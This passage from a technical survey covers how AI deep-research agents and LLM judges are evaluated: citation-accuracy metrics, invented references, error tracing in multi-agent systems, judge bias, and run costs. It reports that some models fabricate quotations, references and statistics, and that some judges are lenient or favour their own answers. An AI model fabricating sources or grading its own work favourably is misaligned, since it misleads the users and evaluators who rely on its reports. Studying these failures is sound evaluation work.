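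An evaluator can also compare meanings using embeddings, the lists of numbers that OpenScholar uses to represent text in its search. A quotation is accepted if its embedding is close enough to that of a real passage. PDF noise barely affects this check, but an invented quotation on the right topic will also pass. For example, if a paper states that a trial enrolled 240 patients and the model misquotes the number as 420, the two sentences have nearly the same embedding.

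Imran and Solanky use text matching. To handle noise, their software cleans up the quotation and the paper in the same way before comparing them. If they still don't match, it removes all the spaces and tries again. Imran and Solanky call the share of quotations that match "citation accuracy", but it measures something different from Du and colleagues' score of the same name. A quotation that appears in the paper may have nothing to do with the claim.

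Eight models answered a sample of 100 questions. Their citation accuracy ranged from 0.700 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.845 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so 15.5% to 30% of each model's quotations had no match in the paper. These figures are best read as an upper limit on invented quotations, because close paraphrases and correct quotations with noise that the clean-up missed also fail to match. Imran and Solanky spot-checked individual questions during development, but nobody has independently validated a sample.

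ResearchQA tests whether a quotation is relevant by comparing it with a list of acceptable passages for each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the questions and the lists. "Citation precision" is the share of a model's quotations that match a passage on the list. ScholarQABench uses the same term for whether a citation helps to support its statement, so the two scores aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most complete answers in ResearchQA but a citation precision of only 0.569. Imran and Solanky conclude that it cites too much, although some of the unmatched quotations may be good evidence that isn't on the list.

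Imran and Solanky had already run into this problem with another metric. Some questions contain a false premise, for example about the placebo group of a study that had none, and the model should point out the mistake. At first, a model passed only if its quotations came from a prepared list. When they accepted any genuine quotation from the paper, scores rose by about 65 percentage points, although the models' behaviour hadn't changed. The new rule may be too lenient, because a model passes if it refuses to answer or if all its quotations are genuine. A model can therefore pass by accepting the false premise and quoting real but irrelevant text.

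Scores on these questions ranged from 0.478 to 0.870. All eight are multiples of 1/23, which suggests that the sample contained only 23 questions of this kind. If so, the gap between the two leading models, at 0.870, and the next two, at 0.783, would be two questions.

A language model without access to the paper can't replace this check. Imran and Solanky had a judge rate how well the answers were grounded in the paper without showing it the text, and the judge gave every system five out of five.

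### Supported but false

A claim can match its source exactly and still be false. A judge who saw only paper B's results table would accept 73.0 as the best score, because the note about the subset is in the appendix.

An agent can also choose its sources badly. Yu and colleagues describe "contradiction neglect", where an agent overlooks conflicting evidence, and "sourcing bias", where it relies too heavily on a prominent source or one it found early. A report with either problem could still have a citation recall of 1, because every statement in it could have a citation that supports it.

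To test whether a claim is true, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the answer, such as the Cochrane reviews in SciConBench. *EMBL AI Librarian* describes ProClaim-eval, which has a similar purpose and contains 419 claims about how proteins interact with other molecules that bind to them. Experts have recorded whether the literature supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain. A system has to search for evidence across several papers and reach the same verdict. The best system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the experts on 80% of the claims.

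An automatic truth check of this quality would therefore be wrong about one claim in five, in a field where experts already agree on the answers. Testing whether a cited text supports a claim is much easier, since the evaluator needs only the claim and the text. This is probably why most benchmarks test only support.

### Missing and invented papers

A system can cite real papers accurately and still miss most of the relevant literature. To measure what it misses, an evaluator needs a list of the papers a good search should find. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) takes its list from a 2006 review of how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. One table in the review draws on 19 experimental papers, some from the 1980s.

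Seven deep-research agents received the same instructions, and each ran five times through its website. The agents had to find up to 20 experimental papers published before 2005 and extract the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the 19 papers, averaging 53.7% per run. GPT-5.5 averaged 38.9%, and Edison, an agent designed for literature search, averaged 29.5%.

The runs behind Opus's average varied widely, finding between 37% and 74% of the papers. A single run could have placed Opus far ahead of GPT-5.5 or slightly behind it. GPT-5.5 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points compared with 14.7 for Opus.

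The length of an agent's list also limits its score. Opus listed about 20.6 papers per run, and roughly ten of them were on the experts' list. Mistral 3.5 listed only 4.4, so it could have found at most 23% of the experts' 19 papers.

An agent with a low share may still have listed other useful papers, because the 2006 review selected papers for a particular model of the heartbeat and the agent may have found other valid measurements. Access was also an obstacle, since 37% of the real papers that the agents cited were behind a paywall or otherwise closed. The reference data from the review also contained several errors, including a wrong temperature and a wrong conversion factor. Romanov and colleagues found these in another part of the study, when they gave language models the papers and had them extract the values. The errors affect the scores for extracted values but not the list of papers.

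Romanov and colleagues also checked by hand whether each cited paper existed. Five of the agents, including Opus, GPT-5.5 and Edison, invented none. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of the 60 different papers it cited over its five runs (45%), and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69 (29%). Another 31 of Qwen's references pointed to real papers but had errors in the authors, year or journal, and the remaining two were fully correct. A check that accepts only exact matches would count those 31 as invented, while one that accepts any similar title might miss the errors.

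Invented references are therefore still common in some 2026 systems and absent from others, at least on this topic. For the better agents, the larger problem was failing to find papers. When Romanov and colleagues supplied eight of the papers, GPT-5.5 extracted 90.3% of the values and experimental conditions correctly using instructions it had written itself. When it also had to find the papers, the figure was 37.1%. The tasks weren't identical, but the size of the difference suggests that most of the loss occurred in the search. Citation precision and recall would not reflect this loss, because both are calculated only from the statements and citations in the answer.

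### Tracing errors through the agents

A citation can support a claim that the agent got from somewhere else. After drafting an answer, OpenScholar checks for claims that lack a citation and adds passages that support them. This lets the reader check those claims and raises citation recall. But the model may have written the claims from memory, so the added citations don't reliably show where they came from.

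The log of a run gives better evidence of whether the agent used a paper it cites. If the agent never opened the paper, it can't have used the full text. But an agent can open a paper and ignore it, so the log can't confirm that it used the paper. A stricter test would be to remove the paper, rerun the last step and see whether the claim changes.

Logs are especially useful when several agents work together. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, a searcher finds and condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. An error can arise at any stage. Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence with the material that the agent that wrote it received, and assign one of four error types.

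Suppose the orchestrator receives two notes, one stating that paper A reports 71.4 on the full test and the other that paper B's 73.0 covers only a subset. It could then make these errors:

- **Hallucination:** it writes 74.1, which isn't in its notes.
- **Uncited input reliance:** it repeats the note about paper B, although the researcher gave no source for it.
- **Uncited output:** both notes have sources, but the orchestrator's sentence has none.
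- **Insufficient citations:** its sentence draws on both notes but cites only paper A.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They sampled up to ten sentences from each agent on each task, giving between 110 and 200 items for each kind of agent. The table shows the share of items with an error.

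| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

With 200 sentences, the margin of error is up to seven percentage points, and probably more because sentences from the same task tend to be similar. The largest differences are well above that. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which copy text or summarise one page at a time, made few errors. AI-Q's searcher summarises all the results of a query together, and 62.0% of its sentences had an error. The systems also use different language models, so the searchers' design may not explain the whole difference.

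Many of these sentences never reach the final report. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also started from the report, selected the sentences that failed the citation recall test and traced each one back. If the orchestrator had handled its material correctly, they tested the agent that supplied it, and so on until they found an error or reached an original web page.

| Final report | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
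|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Hallucinations among all errors | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

Citation recall is low for both MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, but for different reasons. MS-Agent's errors were mostly in the citations. It sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original sources, which a programmer could fix. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real source, probably because it runs every agent on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, according to Hirsch and colleagues. Readers would find invented statistics much more harmful than citation errors, yet the two systems got similar marks for the overall quality of their reports.

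The tracing method probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors. It works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, but the method attributed only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports to it. The labels are also uncertain. They matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and Hirsch and colleagues didn't make the same comparison for the other two systems.

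They used the results to try two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one version, the orchestrator received copied snippets instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they instructed it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction, while report quality stayed about the same. The standard errors of these recall scores are between three and four points, so either gain could be partly or wholly due to chance. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.0 points, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement.

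## How far language models can be trusted as judges

Most of the scores for long answers so far depend on an LLM judge, because expert judgement is slow and expensive. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts about $31 an hour to rank three reports on the same computer science question, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. At that rate, comparing three systems on 100 questions would take about 80 hours and cost about $2,500, and evaluators would have to pay again for every new system.

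### Three forms of judging

A judge can score one answer at a time, compare two, or pick the best of several. Suppose ξ* is a good run, ξ′ is a worse one, and S is the score that the judge gives. The judge is right if

- when scoring: S(ξ*) > S(ξ′),
- when comparing: it chooses ξ* over ξ′, with "tie" as a third option,
- when picking the best: it chooses ξ* from the whole set.

Scoring is convenient for a benchmark because a new system can be added without rerunning the old ones. Developers can use the last form inside an agent that drafts several answers and shows the user only one.

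### Planted errors

*Time to REFLECT* tests whether judges can detect a known error. The researchers took runs and reports from strong agents and had a language model add one error to each, leaving the rest unchanged. A judge passes if it rates the original higher than the altered version. Two annotators checked that each altered version contained the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

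The test, called REFLECT, has 472 cases: 140 errors in an agent's reasoning, 132 in its tool use and 200 in its final report. In one reasoning case, an agent that needs results from a second dark matter experiment searches again for the results it already has. An edit to one report changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound, and an edit to another swaps two citation numbers.

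Fourteen models scored whole runs and reports, one at a time. The table shows how often six of them passed.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | **45.7%** | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | **54.5%** | **47.5%** |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

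The figures in bold are the best of all 14 models. They are below 50%, but so is the chance level, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that misses every error and gives both versions the same score gets 0%. A judge that picked a whole number from 1 to 5 at random would tie in a fifth of the cases and pass 40%. Qwen3-32B, which got 0% on reasoning, probably gave most pairs equal scores and didn't necessarily prefer the damaged runs. The pass rate doesn't separate ties from cases where the damaged version scored higher, which would be much more worrying.

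The best judge passed only 51.8% of the 83 report cases in which the edit made a claim false, removed its evidence or broke its citation. Some planted errors in other cases are very small. One edit changes "admits" to "admit", and giving a long report the same score despite that slip is arguably correct. But only 30 of the 200 report cases concern the quality of expression.

Results varied widely by type of error. GPT-5.4 passed 10 of the 11 cases where the agent had used the wrong kind of tool, but only 20 of the 54 where the agent cited a source that didn't support its claim or stated something not found in any of its sources. The strongest judges in the test date from early 2026, so newer models may do better.

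Judges did much better when they scored one step or passage at a time.

| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: one step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

This comparison makes the step-by-step method look better than it is, because the researchers already knew which step to show the judge. On an ordinary run, an evaluator would have to score every step, pay for each call and deal with false alarms, which REFLECT doesn't measure. Judges were also better at detecting shallow reflection and drift away from the question when they had the whole run or report.

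Scoring qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy separately helped with reports. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on single passages from 23.2% to 56.9%, but lowered Qwen3-32B's pass rate on single reasoning steps from 34.3% to 21.4%. Asking judges to write an analysis before scoring helped mainly the stronger judges, and mainly on reports.

Judges were most accurate when they compared both versions side by side and wrote out their reasoning before deciding. These settings were also among the more expensive. Accuracy generally rose with cost, but judging agent runs was poor value for the money because the runs are long and judges still missed many of the errors in them.

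Accuracy fell when a judge had to pick the original from among four to seven damaged versions, especially with runs. Some of this drop is expected because the judge has to get more comparisons right. If a judge rates the original above any one damaged version 55% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will rate the original above all four only 0.55⁴ ≈ 9% of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the drop should be smaller. Even so, an agent that relies on a judge to choose among many drafts needs a more accurate judge than an agent that compares only two.

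### Agreement with people

Other studies test whether a judge and human experts prefer the same report. Hwang and colleagues collected figures on this agreement from several benchmarks. The table includes ResearchQA by Li and colleagues, which is unrelated to Imran and Solanky's benchmark of the same name.

| Benchmark | Judge and experts agree | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (Li and colleagues) | 75% | 84% |
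| DeepResearch Bench | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| OpenScholar's benchmark | 50% | 68% |

On DeepResearch Bench and ScholarQA-CS2, the judge agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The agreement rates aren't comparable between the two benchmarks, though. For ScholarQA-CS2, Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner, which lowers both the judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other. They also compared six systems, several of them close in quality, and agreement was substantially higher when they kept only three clearly different ones.

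Language-model judges rank systems more reliably than they assess single reports. In 600 comparisons, the Kendall correlation between the experts' preferences and the ScholarQA-CS2 scores was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. When Hwang and colleagues kept only cases where the experts agreed, the correlations rose to 0.60 and 0.36. Averaging over many reports explains much of the gap between systems and single reports. If a judge picks the better system's report 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, that system will win the majority of 100 comparisons about 97% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer reports.

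Experts and judges also agree more when they answer the same question. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preference in only 25.0% of 60 comparisons, but matched their coverage ratings in 58.3%. In a follow-up where the experts and the judge checked the same claims, they agreed on 69% of verdicts for citation recall and 75% for citation precision, and the judge was usually more lenient.

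The highest agreement is reported in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4.1 identified the better of two reports in 91.9% of 160 pairs, even though the reports in each pair were similar in length and not far apart in quality. The better report was the one that another LLM judge had scored higher using a rubric for the question. People then removed cases where they completely disagreed with that judge. The result therefore shows that GPT-4.1 can largely reproduce another model's verdicts without its rubric, on pairs that exclude the most disputed ones.

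Judges do less well against labels that come directly from experts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge configurations on long texts, including research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. Average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 67%. As in REFLECT, giving two texts equal scores counts as an error unless the experts also tied them. Rubrics raised average accuracy on DeepResearch Bench reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, but lowered it on the medical reviews.

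One of their examples shows how a judge can go wrong. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about software syntax and other general matters, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max, the judge, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### Why both results can hold

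A judge can agree with experts on most preferences between reports and still miss most of the errors planted in REFLECT. Two reports on the same question usually differ in many ways, and an expert may prefer one that covers six important points but has a false number to one that covers three points without error. A judge that overlooked the false number would agree with the expert. In REFLECT, the two versions are identical except for the planted error, so a judge can't pass by noticing better coverage or organisation.

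High agreement supports using a judge to rank systems that differ clearly, but not to certify that a particular report is correct or to compare two good systems that differ mainly in rare but serious mistakes.

Judges seem to do better on narrow questions. When Hirsch and colleagues had a judge classify citation errors one sentence at a time, its kappa with the final human labels was 0.62, not far below the 0.71 between the annotators. That test was small, but its result agrees with REFLECT, where judges did better with less text to assess.

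### Bunched scores

Judges often use only a small part of the scale. Imran and Solanky found that scores on a scale of 1 to 5 clustered at the ends unless every level had a concrete description. For example, they defined a 4 for factual accuracy as exactly one minor inaccuracy. Even with such descriptions, the average scores of eight models ranged only from 4.75 to 5.00. The same answers scored from 0.64 to 0.96 on a check of whether they quoted all the required sections of the paper.

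Imran and Solanky take the high scores to mean that the models were accurate on these questions. That is plausible, but a lenient judge would also give high scores. Planting errors in some of the answers would help show whether the judge is lenient.

Liu and colleagues found that judges' scores clustered on a scale of 0 to 100, with 80 and 85 the most common. Reports of clearly different quality received the same score or were ranked in the wrong order. Qwen3-235B-Instruct identified the better report in 52.5% of pairs when it scored each report separately and in 81.3% when it saw both together. The average gap between the two methods across judges was about 25 percentage points.

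### Order effects

Direct comparison avoids many ties, but the order of the reports can affect the verdict. Chen and colleagues showed judges each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. On medical reviews, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode did this for 21.1% of pairs, and GPT-5.2 did it for 55.6%. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

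Overall accuracy can hide how much a judge's verdicts depend on the order of the reports. Liu and colleagues found that changing the order moved accuracy by up to seven percentage points, but the share of verdicts that changed may have been larger. For example, if the better report came first in half the pairs, a judge that always chose the first report would be right about half the time in either order. Swapping the reports would reverse every verdict but barely change the judge's accuracy. A safer method is to run both orders and accept only verdicts that stay the same, which takes twice as many judge calls.

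### Judges related to the model they grade

A judge may also favour its own answers. A strong model might rank its own answer first simply because it is the best, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank other judges gave the same answer, using medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

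The evidence that models prefer their own text is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines results from earlier work on "AI-AI bias" and finds that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable preference for their own. If that is right, using a judge from another company wouldn't reduce the bias in a comparison with human writing. This shared preference could have inflated the organisation score of OpenAI's agent in DeepScholar-Bench.

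A related judge can also be too generous even when it has no preference for the answer's style and the name of the model that wrote the answer is hidden. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a GPT judge may miss errors in a GPT answer because both models lack the same knowledge.

Even a slight bias in the judge matters when scores are close. Imran and Solanky used a Gemini judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for factual accuracy, with 5.00 to Claude Opus 4.7's 4.98. A bias of 0.02 points would be enough to explain that lead. They acknowledged the problem but did not correct for it.

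### Fixed rules for each answer

Evaluators can rely less on a judge by asking for answers that fixed rules can score. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to fill in 100 tables, each with eight rows and eight columns, for a total of 6,400 cells. A table might cover eight carmakers, with eight questions about each. The default scoring rules depend on the type of reference answer.

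| Reference answer | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Within 10%, or within 2 points for a percentage | Right direction but too far off, or within twice the tolerance without a derivation | Anything else |
| Range | Covers at least 80% of the reference range and gives a method | Covers 30 to 80%, or gives no method | Anything else |
| Not available | "Not available", with a reason | A wide range, with a method | Any exact value |

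There is also a score of 0.25 for a marginally relevant attempt.

The "not available" rule penalises made-up precise figures, which a judge might otherwise reward for their detail. For example, one cell is for the profit margin on a Qualcomm chip line, which the company doesn't publish. An agent gets full credit for explaining that the figure isn't available and none for giving an exact percentage.

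GPT-5.5 applied the grading rules to every cell, and its kappa with two human graders was 0.82 on a sample of 200 cells. Agreement was above 0.90 for exact values and "not available" answers, and lower for ranges. GPT-5.5 also had the highest score of the models tested, 33.4% compared with 31.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rules leave less room for bias than an overall rating does, but slight leniency towards its own answers could still explain a 1.6-point lead.

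Fixed rules also depend on correct reference values. Xie and colleagues give the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle as 38,200 yuan, with an accepted range of 35,000 to 42,000. They calculate it by multiplying the car division's revenue (602 billion yuan) by its margin (20.2%) and dividing by 4.27 million vehicles, but this gives about 28,500 yuan, which is outside the range. They say GPT-5.5's answer is 34% too low because it mistakenly used the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan, but that calculation gives about 36,800 yuan, which is inside the range. At least one of the published figures must be wrong. Readers can find the inconsistency because the benchmark publishes its derivations, but they could not recalculate a judge's overall score of 85.

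These rules make the test much narrower. Experts choose the rows and columns in advance and prepare 64 reference answers for each table, so the agent doesn't have to decide what matters. The scores don't measure how well an agent explains conflicting studies or organises a long answer. The tables cover companies and industries, but the format could suit scientific questions with numerical answers, such as the calcium-binding measurements that Romanov and colleagues had agents collect. It would not suit a question like how researchers evaluate diversity in recommendation systems, because choosing the relevant points is a large part of answering it.

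## Counting tokens and money

Two agents can give equally good answers at very different prices, so evaluators also measure what each answer costs. Most of the cost usually comes from the tokens that language models read and write, but several other items can add to it, some of them easy to overlook.

| Item | What it includes | Why a count may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Text the model processes for the first time | It may be a tiny part of all input |
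| Cached input | Text the provider has already processed and bills at a lower price | A field named "input tokens" may exclude it |
| Output | The answer, tool calls and hidden reasoning | Readers see only the answer |
| Helper models | Calls that summarise or rank passages | They may have a separate log |
| Search and page reading | Fees for search engines and for services that turn web pages into text | Other companies send these bills |
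| Retries and failed runs | Calls that led to no usable answer | An average may cover only finished runs |
| Preparation of the corpus | Splitting, summarising and indexing the papers | The builder pays before anyone asks a question |

Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before it replies. Providers charge for it as output, although users see at most a summary.

### Why long runs are expensive

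Because each call processes the whole context window again, total input grows much faster than the window itself. Suppose the starting prompt has p tokens and each call leaves d more in the context, counting both what the model writes and what the tool returns. The first call then reads p tokens, the next reads p + d, and call number k reads p + (k − 1)d. Over T calls, the total input is

Tp + d × (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = Tp + dT(T − 1)/2.

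With p = 2,000, d = 5,000 and T = 20, the total is 40,000 + 950,000 = 990,000 tokens. The last call holds only 97,000, about a tenth of that total. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's context, distinguishes these two measures as token consumption and peak context.

The formula contains the square of T, so a run with twice as many calls uses about four times as many input tokens (3.98 million for 40 calls). *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in records of agent runs, mostly on coding tasks. Among runs with contexts of similar size, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as those with fewer.

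The order of reading also affects how many tokens the agent processes. In the made-up run on the benchmark question, the agent needed six model calls, one for each of its five steps and one for the answer. Excluding the instructions and its own writing, the model read 0, 3,000, 7,000, 10,000, 13,000 and 36,311 tokens in these calls, a total of 69,311. The agent loaded only 31% as much text as the search-and-read pipeline but processed 59% as many tokens, assuming the pipeline read its 116,555 tokens once and answered in a single call. If the agent had opened paper B in full right after the search and then continued as before, the total would have been 129,244 tokens, more than the pipeline's.

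An agent can limit the re-reading by requesting several pages at once. If the 20-call agent collected the same 95,000 tokens of material in five batches of 19,000, it would need six model calls and 297,000 input tokens instead of 990,000. Models differ greatly in how much they batch their requests. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same tools and 220 investment research questions. GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 46.3 tool calls per question in 8.9 turns (calls to the model), while Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 24.8 tool calls, made one at a time, in 25.9 turns. The number of tool calls is therefore a poor guide to how often a model re-reads its context.

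### What caching saves

Providers can store their processing of text that they have already received. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, they charge less for that part. At illustrative prices of $2 per million fresh tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, the input for the 20-call run costs $1.98 without caching. With caching, each of the 97,000 tokens in the final context is fresh once, and the other 893,000 are repeats:

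0.097 × $2 + 0.893 × $0.20 ≈ $0.37.

Real price lists have more categories. Some providers, Anthropic among them, charge separately for writing text into the cache and for reading it back, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains. Park and colleagues calculate the cost of one call as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O,

where R, W, U and O are the numbers of tokens read from the cache, written to the cache, sent as uncached input and produced as output, and each p is the matching price. For GPT-6.1 Sol they paid $0.11, $2.75, $2.20 and $11.00 per million tokens, including a 10% surcharge from Amazon's cloud service. Writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, but reading costs only 5% as much, so caching pays off if the model reads the text even once more.

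At these prices, the input for the 20-call run still costs about $0.36. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per call, the output adds $0.22. Output would then be 2% of the tokens but 38% of the cost, so the total number of tokens used is a poor measure of cost.

As runs get longer, even discounted re-reading becomes expensive. At the illustrative prices, cached tokens account for 48% of the input cost of the 20-call run and 66% for the 40-call run. Park and colleagues found that cache reads made up as much as 73% of the total cost, including output, in their longest runs. Very long contexts can also trigger a surcharge. The GPT models that Park and colleagues used cost twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output once a call exceeds 272,000 input tokens. The example agent would pass that limit at its 56th call.

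The saving from caching depends on the workload. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on research questions from DeepResearch Bench with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 40 sessions per condition and a 10,000-token starting prompt. *ACEM* (2026), a paper on estimating agent costs, reports that caching saved 41 to 80% in those tests. Caching saved only 35 to 40% in *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), where the agents' contexts stayed fairly small as they examined software projects.

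Caching also makes token logs easy to misread. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examines recorded sessions of software agents in which cache reads were 94.75% of all tokens and output was 0.36%. The API's input field counted only uncached input, which was 0.017%. Adding the input and output fields would therefore have counted only 0.38% of the tokens. Pricing every token as uncached would have made the opposite mistake, charging full price for 0.94 billion tokens read from the cache.

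Shortening the context saves tokens but doesn't always save money. If software changes something early in the context, the provider can no longer reuse its processing of anything after that point. If the 20-call agent pauses before its 11th call and has a helper model condense the 50,000 tokens gathered to 5,000, total input falls from 990,000 to 590,000 tokens, including the 50,000 that the helper reads. But the helper's input is fresh, and so is the summary when the main model first reads it, so fresh input rises from 97,000 to 147,000 tokens. The input cost rises from $0.37 to $0.38, before the charge for writing the summary. With a cheaper helper model or a longer run, condensing the context would save money.

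### Whose prices, and which costs

Prices change, so two evaluations a few months apart can give different costs for identical runs. In AstaBench, Bragg and colleagues avoid this by logging how many tokens of each kind an agent uses and multiplying the counts by prices from a fixed copy of a public list, which users of the software library litellm maintain. If the team updates its copy, it recalculates every earlier result with the new prices.

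The cost calculation includes cache discounts because an agent's design affects how much it saves from them, and some providers apply them automatically. It excludes discounts for accepting slower service, such as batch processing, because they depend on how long the user is willing to wait, and the same agent could run with or without them. The resulting figure is useful for comparing agents but may differ from what a user would pay today. It also omits the cost of running the search tools because it is calculated from model usage.

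A model with a lower price per token can still make a run more expensive. In Bragg and colleagues' 2025 tests, Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet. But in a simple agent that alternated reasoning with tool calls, the cheaper models often took more steps or got stuck in loops, and the agent could cost twice as much to run. The formula for total input may help explain this. If input grows with the square of the number of calls, a model at a third of the price loses its advantage once it makes about 1.7 times as many calls, and a model at a twenty-fifth of the price loses it at five times as many.

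In FrontierFinance, Zhang and colleagues count the cost of the language model that runs the agent, with cached input priced at its own rate. They exclude outside services, storage and the data index because they found precise estimates hard to obtain. By this measure, Claude Fable 5 with an open-source set of tools cost $4.06 per question, and the high-effort version of Samaya's own system cost $1.81. Samaya built the benchmark, and its system uses an in-house index and retrieval engine that may reduce the work left to the language model. The 2.2-fold difference leaves out the cost of that index and engine. It also leaves out the cost of web searches and market data for the open-source tools, so it isn't clear how far a full account would narrow the gap.

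Even the model's share of the cost can be unavailable. Zhang and colleagues give no cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's built-in search because they couldn't get a fair estimate from the combined service.

Outside fees, such as charges for web searches, matter most when an agent's model cost is low. In FrontierFinance, GPT 5.6 Sol used 44.8% of its tool calls for web searches, or about 21 searches per question. If each search cost, say, one cent, the searches would add $0.21 to a model cost of $3.03, or 7%. For an agent with a model cost of five cents, six searches at that fee would more than double the total cost.

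Preparing a corpus is a fixed cost. If it costs F and the system later answers N questions at c each, the full cost per question is c + F/N. A $10,000 index that saves ten cents per question pays for itself after 100,000 questions. A benchmark with 100 questions can't show whether a system will be used that much, so an evaluator should report F separately instead of dividing it by the number of test questions. The cost of the summaries that Qian and colleagues generated in advance for their preprint collection should be reported separately for the same reason.

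Park and colleagues show that how documents are prepared can affect the cost of each run. They stored the same documents in several ways and asked agents to find answers to the same questions. Agents made 3 to 6 search turns per run on average when the files had descriptive names and were in a single folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names and were in a tree of folders ten levels deep. Across models and layouts, searching accounted for 22 to 50% of the cost of a run.

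### One growing context or many short calls

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports costs for three kinds of agent on the same task. Each agent receives an early-stage research question and searches a corpus of 191,000 computer science papers for earlier papers whose ideas could help answer it. The researchers who led the original projects had judged which papers qualified. The agents return a ranked list, not a written answer, so the costs cover only searching and ranking.

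The grep agent uses text commands to search titles and abstracts for words and patterns. The deep research agent divides the question into parts, then searches, reads abstracts and reflects on what is missing. Both include everything they have found so far in each new call. The tool-calling agent searches in up to five rounds. The model then scores each paper found in a separate short call that contains only the question, the title and the abstract.

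| Agent | Model | Tool calls | Model calls | Cost per question | Cost of all 894 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grep | GPT-4.1 | 20.3 | 18.5 | $0.37 | $332 |
| Tool-calling | GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 44.3 | $0.05 | $42 |
| Deep research | o3 | 14.3 | 18.3 | $0.39 | $345 |
| Grep | Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.3 | 20.2 | $1.14 | $1,016 |
| Tool-calling | Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.9 | 63.2 | $1.32 | $1,178 |
| Deep research | Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.7 | 12.4 | $1.39 | $1,240 |

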